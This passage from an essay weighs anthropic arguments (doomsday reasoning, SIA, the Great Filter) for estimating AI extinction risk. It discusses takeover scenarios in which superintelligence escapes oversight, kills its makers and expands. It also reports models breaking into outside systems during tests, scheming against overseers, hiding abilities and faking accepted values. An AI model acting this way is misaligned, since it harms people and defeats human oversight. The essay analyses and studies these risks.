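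The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that the list is incomplete, since AI systems with good goals might restrain those with bad ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth route to survival, and agree that their method gives an upper limit on the risk because it may leave out others. Any route they have overlooked might also be open to other civilisations, which makes it less likely that nearly all of them fail.

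Whether a danger is common or local also depends on the reference class. In an infinite universe, some distant planets have the same companies as Earth, using the same training methods. If we don't know whether those methods are safe, we don't know what fraction of these planets survive, so our uncertainty is about a frequency. If the reference class includes every kind of civilisation, this uncertainty has a negligible effect on our estimate, because planets so similar to Earth are a tiny share of the class. But if the class includes only people on planets whose history has matched ours up to now, even a danger from one company's methods is common to the whole class.

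### The case that AI threatens every civilisation

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI could be the "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise in our galaxy and that they all develop AI early in their technical history.

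The danger begins before AI becomes superintelligent. Competing groups use it as a weapon, and its rapid decisions can escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended. Garrett's example is a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. If a civilisation avoids this and builds superintelligence, the systems improve too fast for anyone to oversee. They may have no reason to keep supplying biological beings with energy and space, and could wipe them out with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would protect a species, because a machine would gain little from joining with a body that needs constant maintenance.

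Settling several planets would reduce the danger. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the failure, and remote outposts could test advanced systems without risking everyone. Garrett thinks this protection would come too late. AI research mainly requires computation and data, while space travel requires scarce energy and materials and must be done in a very harsh environment. Superintelligence could therefore arrive within decades, but a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries. Regulation is also likely to lag behind, because countries have different priorities, some will bend the rules, and researchers are spread around the world. Garrett concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years, which he considers consistent with our failure to find aliens.

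The comparison between computing and space travel is the best part of this case, because it rests mostly on physics that is the same everywhere. Even so, a species on a small planet with weak gravity, or with a habitable neighbour, might spread to other planets before it develops AI. The argument about regulation depends more on conditions on Earth, since it assumes nations with conflicting interests. Garrett also urges governments to regulate AI quickly, although he says this may be "very difficult, if not impossible". If regulation could save us, it could presumably save some other civilisations too, and the filter would then stop fewer of them than he suggests.

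Bailey (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* by comparing AI with other dangers. Bailey reasons that a filter must act too quickly for an intelligent species to respond, and climate change is comparatively slow. Nuclear weapons require rare expertise, the countries that have them fear retaliation, and humanity has already survived them for decades. Bailey considers AI a better candidate because it is harder to control and people often underestimate its risks.

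The point about surviving nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be left to study a nuclear war that ended humanity. Bailey himself warns that we underestimate catastrophes such as asteroid impacts for this reason. He also relies on the principle that Earth is a representative planet. This may justify expecting other civilisations to develop AI, but we can't generalise from AI's effect on Earth because we don't yet know what it will be.

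*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of the species that has it. It argues that this is a structural consequence of intelligence, with every major ability bringing a corresponding danger, and that artificial general intelligence might repeat the pattern in machines. If this is right, all technical species are capable of destroying themselves. But the doomsday argument depends on how often they do so, which is a separate question.

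### Reasons to think AI doom is unusual

AI could threaten every civilisation but destroy only a minority of them. It would explain our early position well only if it destroyed all but a tiny fraction of civilisations.

It is hard to see why AI would leave so few survivors. AI would destroy every civilisation only if every species that can build dangerous AI did so and lost control of it. Small differences between species could prevent this. Some may be more cautious or better at cooperating, and some may learn to control machines while the machines are still weak. If making AI follow instructions turns out to be fairly easy, a civilisation might survive without solving the harder problem of giving AI good values. Olum has the same difficulty with every proposed cause of civilisations' deaths.

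*On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) counts AI and robotics among the possible great filters, but says that science and technology may well develop along different and more sustainable paths. This is a reason to doubt that all civilisations repeat our history, though it doesn't tell us how many take a safer path.

Another objection is that AI may stop the civilisations that survive it from expanding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that AI makes civilisations more rational, and that they then stop expanding into space if their main motive was prestige. The reply is that what counts as rational depends on a civilisation's goals. One that wants to preserve its knowledge or guard against disaster has good reasons to send out probes or archives even if it doesn't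 care about prestige. Popov's proposal could explain D without any catastrophe, but only if AI had the same effect on almost every civilisation.

None of this gives a survival rate. Both sides take a scenario for one planet and apply it to millions of others, and people who think AI is extremely dangerous on Earth can reasonably disagree about how common that danger is elsewhere.

### Similar failures at several developers

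Evidence from Earth might still help to separate difficulties common to all civilisations from mistakes specific to ours. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar cases at other developers.

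These cases make it hard to blame the problem on one careless company, but they are much weaker evidence that learning systems are difficult to control on every planet. The leading developers all train large neural networks on human writing, refine them by rewarding success at tasks, read the same research and hire one another's staff. We should expect to see the problem at all of them whether it comes from this shared method or is universal, so finding it at a third or fourth company does little to show which explanation is right.

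Failures in systems built in very different ways would be more informative about whether AI threatens all civilisations. Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which recent models schemed against their overseers, hid their abilities, or pretended to have accepted new values. They were replying to Rory Svarc's complaint that some of their earlier examples of badly specified goals were several years old. But older examples are useful here because they are more likely to come from other kinds of system. If the same problem appears under several unrelated methods, it is more likely to come from learning itself. Still, humans designed all of these systems, and no experiment on Earth can remove that limitation.

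Even a fault specific to today's method of building AI could affect some other civilisations, because they might also discover that the easiest way is to train a large network on everything their members have written. The effect on our own estimate depends on how many of them use this method.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose two theories about AI are equally likely: a hard theory, on which 1% of civilisations survive it, and an easy theory, on which 90% do. Every survivor becomes a million times larger than a civilisation that AI destroys, and machines don't count as observers. Before considering D, your chance of survival is the average of 1% and 90%, or 45.5%, so the risk is 54.5%.

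If the correct theory holds for all civilisations, the average civilisation is about 90 times smaller on the hard theory than on the easy one. D is therefore 90 times as probable on the hard theory, which rises from 50% to 98.9%. The risk becomes

0.989 × 99% + 0.011 × 10% ≈ 98%

Now suppose you know that each civilisation has a 54.5% chance of catastrophe, independently of the others. You no longer have any theory to revise, so the risk stays at 54.5%.

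Between these extremes, only some civilisations take our route to AI. Let s be the fraction that do, let x be their survival rate (1% or 90%), and suppose that half of the others survive whichever theory is true. The fraction of all civilisations that survive is then

f_L = s × x + (1 − s) × 0.5

If s is one half, f_L is 25.5% on the hard theory and 70% on the easy one. D favours the hard theory by 70 to 25.5, or about 2.7 to 1, and the risk rises to about 75%.

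| How far other civilisations share our danger | How strongly D favours the hard theory | Risk after D |
|---|---|---|
| All of them share it | 90 to 1 | 98% |
| Half of them share it | 2.7 to 1 | 75% |
| 1% of them share it | 1.02 to 1 | 55% |
| Each has the same known chance, drawn separately | No theory to revise | 54.5% |

The risk estimate depends as much on whether the other civilisations survive as on how many there are. If only 1% take our route but none of the others ever survive, all large civilisations come from our route. D then favours the hard theory by about 89 to 1, and the risk is again 98%.

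The same method works for the survival routes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat them as layers of protection and multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, to get the risk. Someone who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working puts the risk at 6.25%. The risk is about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

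The person who starts at 6.25% might assume that a technical plateau and alignment each work either everywhere or nowhere, while bans and oversight each succeed independently in half of all civilisations. If the plateau and alignment both fail, three-quarters of civilisations still survive, so D is only slightly more probable than if every civilisation survived, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 7.7%. If bans and oversight each succeed in only 1% of civilisations, the risk rises from about 25% to about 92%. A common difficulty therefore has little effect on the estimate if many civilisations survive it through local measures.

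### When something else destroys nearly everyone

The example so far assumes that every civilisation that survives AI grows large. Suppose instead that a later obstacle, unrelated to AI, stops all but one in ten million of them. Large civilisations then contain less than a tenth of all people, whether AI is hard or easy to survive. The chance that a random observer finds D is 99.9% if AI is hard to survive and 92% if it is easy. Finding D is therefore only weak evidence that AI is hard to survive, and the risk from AI rises only from 54.5% to about 56%.

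The obstacle has to be extremely severe for this to happen. If it let 1% of civilisations through, the few that grew large would still contain nearly all people, and the risk from AI would still be 98%. But even if you give a severe obstacle only a 1% chance of existing beforehand, D raises that chance to more than 99%, because the obstacle explains our early position much better than AI does. The risk from AI would then be about 57%.

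This makes the 98% figure very fragile, because reaching it requires you to be almost certain that no other cause keeps nearly all civilisations small. The laws of physics might make interstellar travel impossible, civilisations might generally prefer to stay at home, or there might be obstacles that nobody has thought of yet.

### What the advice would change for AI

Based on their distinction, Knobe and colleagues recommend worrying more about whether astronomers have missed a large number of asteroids than about the orbit of each one. They would also worry more about whether we underestimate how deadly exploding stars are to nearby life than about whether a specific nearby star will explode.

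For AI, the equivalent would be to worry more that alignment is harder than it looks, that oversight always falls behind as systems improve, or that intelligent species nearly always race to build AI. The argument gives no extra reason to worry about one company's security or the outcome of one election, though there may be good ordinary reasons to do so. Researchers already study these difficulties, so the advice would mainly change how much they worry rather than what they work on.

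A higher risk doesn't necessarily make work to reduce it more valuable, either. Suppose a research programme would raise our chance of survival by five percentage points if the easy theory is true, but by only half a point if the hard theory is. Before considering D, the expected gain is 2.75 points. If the danger is common to all civilisations, D makes the hard theory almost certain and the gain falls to about 0.55 points.

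Someone in that position might prefer a route to survival that avoids the technical problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that each route calls for different work. People who hope for alignment should try to make AI safer and treat it well, while people who hope for a ban should prepare to use an accident to win support for one. These aims can conflict, because better safety methods might prevent the small accident that would have persuaded governments to stop before a larger one. However, D doesn't clearly favour bans. If most civilisations managed to ban dangerous AI and then grew large, our early position would be just as surprising as if most of them had solved alignment.

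Gerig and colleagues recommend spending heavily on ways to avert known threats and on colonising space, since civilisations that do so are more likely to survive. But other civilisations can work out the same advice, and if many follow it and almost all still fail, it can't be enough. Garrett also recommends spreading to other planets, but he expects machines to be better suited to space than people, so a settlement on Mars might not be safe from an AI that had taken over the Earth.

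## What the absence of visible aliens adds

Someone who accepts SIA can treat every form of the doomsday argument as cancelled, so the argument gives them no reason to change their estimate of AI risk. The absence of visible aliens could still change it. Nobody from another star has settled here, and astronomers see no sign that anyone has spread through space. Combined with SIA, this makes it likely that almost no civilisations at our stage go on to expand. Whether AI could be what stops them depends on what it does after defeating its makers.

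### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that colonises the universe: a suitable star system, something that can reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and colonisation.

Life on Earth has tended to fill every niche it could reach, and Hanson expects at least some members of an advanced civilisation to do the same in space. Within a million years, they could be spreading at close to the speed of light and visibly rebuilding what they reach. Yet simple physical processes explain what astronomers see in our galaxy and others. None of a billion trillion stars seems to have produced such an expansion, so at least one of the steps leading to one must be much less likely than it looks. Hanson calls the combined obstacle posed by these steps the Great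 Filter.

If the hard step was an early one, such as the first cell, we have already passed it and are probably very rare. If it is still to come, our prospects are poor. Hanson therefore thinks evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. He adds that Gott's and Leslie's arguments have a different basis and depend more on other assumptions. The emptiness of space shows only how large the filter is, so we need other evidence to work out where it lies.

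### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) uses SIA to locate the filter. Her illustration, as described in Hanson's *Very Bad News*, has three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter acts before life begins in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonisation in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. If the worlds are equally likely before SIA is applied, SIA gives the third a probability of three-fifths, because it contains three of the five planets where we might be.

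The shift can be much larger with realistic numbers of planets. Xu quotes an example from Grace in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. In it, someone thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects future obstacles to stop at most nine civilisations in ten. After applying SIA, that person should be fairly confident that a large part of the filter lies ahead.

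SIA cancels the doomsday argument but produces a gloomy result of its own. The next table shows how, using invented numbers. In the table, civilisations at our stage are either common or a thousand times rarer, and either nearly all of them expand or nearly all fail.

| Kind of universe | At first | After SIA | After SIA and finding space empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, nearly all expand | 25% | 49.95% | 0% |
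| Common, nearly all fail | 25% | 49.95% | 99.8% |
| Rare, nearly all expand | 25% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Rare, nearly all fail | 25% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

SIA alone makes it very likely that civilisations are common, but leaves our chance of expanding at 50%. The absence of visible aliens then rules out the universe in which civilisations are common and usually expand. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the universe in which they are common but fail to expand, so our chance of expanding drops to 0.1%. Without SIA, the same observation would leave three equally likely universes and lower our chance only to a third.

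*Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* summarises Grace's thesis, in which she found that Neal's full non-indexical conditioning gives similar results to SIA. SSA also raises the expected size of future filters, but only for filters between stages of development that the reference class includes.

### Objections to Grace's argument

Stuart Armstrong at first accepted the argument, then objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it ignores time. A civilisation that arose 2,000 years after its galaxy formed would have no reason to suspect a filter, because it would probably be the first. SIA also favours a universe with no filter, in which civilisations everywhere reach our stage at about the same time and haven't had time to spread. Armstrong still expected SIA to increase the chance of doom slightly.

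His exception requires civilisations throughout the galaxy all to reach our stage within about ten million years of each other, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in that time, which is roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

Another objection is that we know we are on Earth, so civilisations elsewhere can't be us and shouldn't count. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises this point and then withdraws it. Suppose there are four planets, and life arises on only one if the filter is early but on all four if it is late. Life on Earth then has a one-in-four chance if the filter is early and is certain if it is late. Our presence here therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though no other planet could contain us.

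In an infinite universe, SIA can't rank theories by their number of observers. As a commenter on Armstrong's post noted, Grace's argument then fails, but SIA also stops cancelling universal doomsday. Comparing theories by their density of observers instead restores both the cancellation and Grace's argument, so SIA doesn't let us avoid both pessimistic conclusions at once.

### The same shift as universal doomsday

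Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, work out the size of the shift. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage in a given volume of space, q the fraction of them that go on to expand between galaxies, and v the speed at which they do so, as a fraction of the speed of light. The share of space that is still unoccupied today is

e^(−γqv³s)

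where s is a number that depends on the history of the universe. The number of civilisations now at our stage, in unoccupied space, is proportional to γ times this share, and SIA weights each theory by that number.

Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord give it the vague prior, proportional to 1/γ. This cancels the factor of γ. Adding up over all values of γ then leaves 1/(qv³s), so the probability of each value of q changes according to

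P(q) → P(q)/q

with a further adjustment to make the probabilities add up to 1.

Under SSA alone, datum D gave almost the same factor, 1/f_L. If every value of q between one in a million and one is equally likely at first, its average falls from 50% to 7%, as the chance of survival did under universal doomsday with R at a million. So someone who adopts SIA to avoid that result can still reach it from the emptiness of our part of space. But the factor depends on γ possibly being large. If you were certain that civilisations are too rare to have filled much of space even if they all expanded, your estimate of q would hardly change.

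The shift also satisfies the 2006 restriction. Olson and Ord split q into the chances of getting past several independent obstacles, and the same adjustment applies to each chance, provided every civilisation faces that obstacle.

The prediction about expansion speed offers an indirect test. If you initially think the greatest practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light, the factor of 1/v³ makes the lower speed 729 times as likely as the higher one, because slower expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. If engineers find that much higher speeds are practical, this would count against the reasoning that also predicts greater danger. Only our own successful expansion would reverse the adjustment to q, and that would come too late to help us plan. A survey of the sky that found no expanding civilisations would not reverse it.

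### Whether a destructive AI would be visible

AI can explain why space is empty only if it usually prevents its makers from expanding and doesn't expand itself. A machine that killed its makers and converted one galaxy after another would occupy space just as they would have. So q in the formula must include expansion by machines that have replaced their makers. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* similarly argues that civilisations may well destroy themselves, but that this is very different from an indifferent AI with an unlimited appetite for resources.

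Very few exceptions would be enough to fill the universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models machines that spread from galaxy to galaxy and make each one unable to produce observers like us. If the machines could start spreading 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half of the universe by now even with only one galaxy in a million ever launching them. With ten in a million, they would have filled 99.9%. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough to fill half.

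Fast expansion is hard to see coming, because its light arrives only slightly before the machines do. Suppose half of the universe is full and we live in the empty half. By Olson and Ord's formulas, if civilisations expand at a tenth of the speed of light, we could in principle see about 700 of them. If they expand at nine-tenths, we should expect to see only 0.26, which means a 77% chance of seeing none. Seeing no aliens is therefore strong evidence against slow machine expansion, provided our telescopes would notice it, but weak evidence against fast expansion.

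Nothing has filled our own region, which is evidence against fast expansion, but the strength of that evidence depends on the anthropic rule. Kipping points out that even if an infinite universe is 99.9% full, some regions remain empty, and all observers like us live in them. Under SSA, finding ourselves in an empty region therefore tells us very little about how much of the universe is full.

SIA favours theories with more observers in empty regions. Kipping assumes that a fixed fraction of civilisations expand, so the number of these observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where λ is the rate of expansions and k is a constant. This number is largest when about 63% of the universe is full, so Kipping concludes that SIA supports the existence of expansions. Olson and Ord instead let the fraction that expand, q, vary. In their model, a universe can have more civilisations without more expansions,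 so SIA favours a small q.

Astronomers are unlikely to find out soon whether we are alone. In one scenario from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, expanding civilisations become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one within the next century is one in twenty million. A future of this sort is highly probable under SIA. The probability that we are alone is higher under SSA with a reference class of observers in intelligent civilisations than it is under SIA.

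### AI that destroys its makers and then stops

Garrett's proposal that AI destroys civilisations within 100 to 200 years fits the silence if the machines don't last either. He estimates the number of civilisations now sending radio signals in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions and then by the lifetime L of a communicating civilisation. He puts the astronomical factors at about 0.1 per year. For the chances of life, intelligence and technology together he takes an optimistic 0.1, which gives

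N ≈ 0.01 × L

A lifetime of 100 to 200 years therefore implies one or two communicating civilisations in the galaxy, few enough for radio searches to have missed them.

But biologists often suggest far lower values for the second factor. If it were one in a billion, N would be only 0.01 even if civilisations lasted 100 million years. The silence is therefore compatible with short lifetimes but doesn't require them.

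Garrett's optimistic figures also make his explanation harder to defend. They imply one new technical civilisation every 100 years, or about 100 million over ten billion years if the rate was constant. Garrett acknowledges that a machine civilisation could spread through the galaxy. If one in a million of those civilisations had left behind machines that spread, there would have been about 100 expansions in our galaxy. For his explanation to hold, AI would have to destroy its makers and then fail or not spread almost every time. The nuclear war in Garrett's scenario might destroy both the makers and their AI, but a superintelligence that deliberately eliminated its makers would probably have the means to continue without them.

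Dougan (2026) suggests in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* that civilisations disappear because people have too few children, and that their machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop operating once nobody is left to use them. It isn't clear why consciousness should matter here. A probe that can repair and copy itself doesn't need experiences to keep operating, or its makers' instructions if it has already escaped their control.

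Machines might instead expand without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes small probes that hibernate for long periods, use little power and leave living worlds alone. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Surveys for the waste heat of galaxy-wide industry would miss these probes. But the paper argues that they would probably have left objects in or near the Solar System, so the fact that we know of none is still evidence against such an expansion. It concludes that the filter probably comes before a civilisation can run self-sustaining industry in space.

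An AI that destroyed its makers to get their resources would have little reason to leave other planets untouched. Quiet expansion therefore better explains how a careful civilisation could escape notice than how a hostile AI could.

### An obstacle in our past

The filter may lie entirely in the past. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks in the development of life. Xu cites work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues suggesting that estimates of how often life begins could be wrong by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Given this uncertainty, it would not be surprising if we were alone in the observable universe.

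We can't easily rule this out from our own history. Hanson imagines someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the two hardest take about 0.24 hours each, even though one would take ten times as long as the other on average. Similarly, life's early appearance on Earth doesn't prove that it begins easily, because we could exist only on a planet where every necessary step happened in time.

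Without SIA, the emptiness of space is fairly unworrying if there is an early filter. If we give an 80% chance to civilisations being so rare that we would see none anyway, and a 50% chance that civilisations usually expand, whether they are rare or common, then seeing empty space lowers our chance of expanding only from 50% to 44%. With SIA, a small initial chance that civilisations are common can outweigh nearly all the evidence for an early filter, so appealing to an early filter mainly helps people who reject SIA.

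### The simulation reply

Drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu accepts SIA for the sake of argument and asks where else observers like us might exist. A civilisation that spread between galaxies could use a small part of its resources to simulate people at our stage of history. If they were conscious, these simulated people could vastly outnumber everyone on planets whose civilisations fail. In Xu's example they are a trillion times as numerous, so SIA favours successful expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one.

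SIA then implies that we are almost certainly in a simulation, and it does not strongly favour any particular survival rate for unsimulated civilisations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* similarly found that SIA no longer implied doom once the model included simulations of people like us.

This removes Grace's conclusion about civilisations in general but gives little reassurance about our own future. Simulating a few centuries on one planet takes far less computing power than simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy, so most simulations of people like us might end before their inhabitants could expand. If we assume we are not in a simulation, the simulated people no longer count and Grace's argument applies again.

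The reply doesn't favour human survival over an AI takeover either, because machines that had replaced their makers could run the simulations too. Xu doesn't endorse SIA, and someone who finds it absurd to infer from their own existence that they are in a simulation also has a reason to distrust the argument for a late filter.

### Limits on each kind of AI catastrophe

Kipping's figures suggest a rough upper limit on how often civilisations end in a takeover by an AI that expands. The table shows the largest share of civilisations that could start expanding at a tenth of the speed of light without filling more than half of the universe.

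| Civilisations that have reached our stage | Largest share that could have expanded |
|---|---|
| One per galaxy | 1 in a million |
| One per thousand galaxies | 1 in a thousand |
| One per million galaxies, or fewer | No limit |

The ceiling therefore applies only if civilisations are common. For expansion near the speed of light, the shares are about a thousand times smaller, but we can treat them as limits only if we assume SIA, because under SSA our empty region is hardly surprising. The ceiling is on a frequency, so it limits our own risk only if we have no evidence that AI on Earth is unusually likely to expand.

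The absence of visible aliens puts no upper limit on the probability of catastrophes in which AI kills everyone and then fails, or confines humanity to one planet and stays there itself. If such outcomes are common to all civilisations, SIA makes them more probable, but it does the same for every other universal obstacle. An AI disaster from which humanity recovers and later expands can't be the filter, so the emptiness of space is not direct evidence of how probable it is.

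The absence of visible aliens can raise or lower the total risk from AI. Suppose you know that civilisations are common and that nearly all of them share one fate. You give a 50% chance that they expand through space, 30% that AI takes over and expands, 5% that AI destroys its makers but doesn't expand, and 15% that they fail in some other way. Seeing no aliens rules out the first two fates, so the total risk from AI falls from 35% to 25%. If you had instead given 15% to AI that doesn't expand and 5% to other failures, the total would have risen from 45% to 75%.

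In both cases, a takeover by expanding AI becomes less likely only because all expansion becomes less likely. The evidence counts equally against a future in which humanity spreads through space, so it gives no reason to think that a civilisation that does expand will still control its machines.
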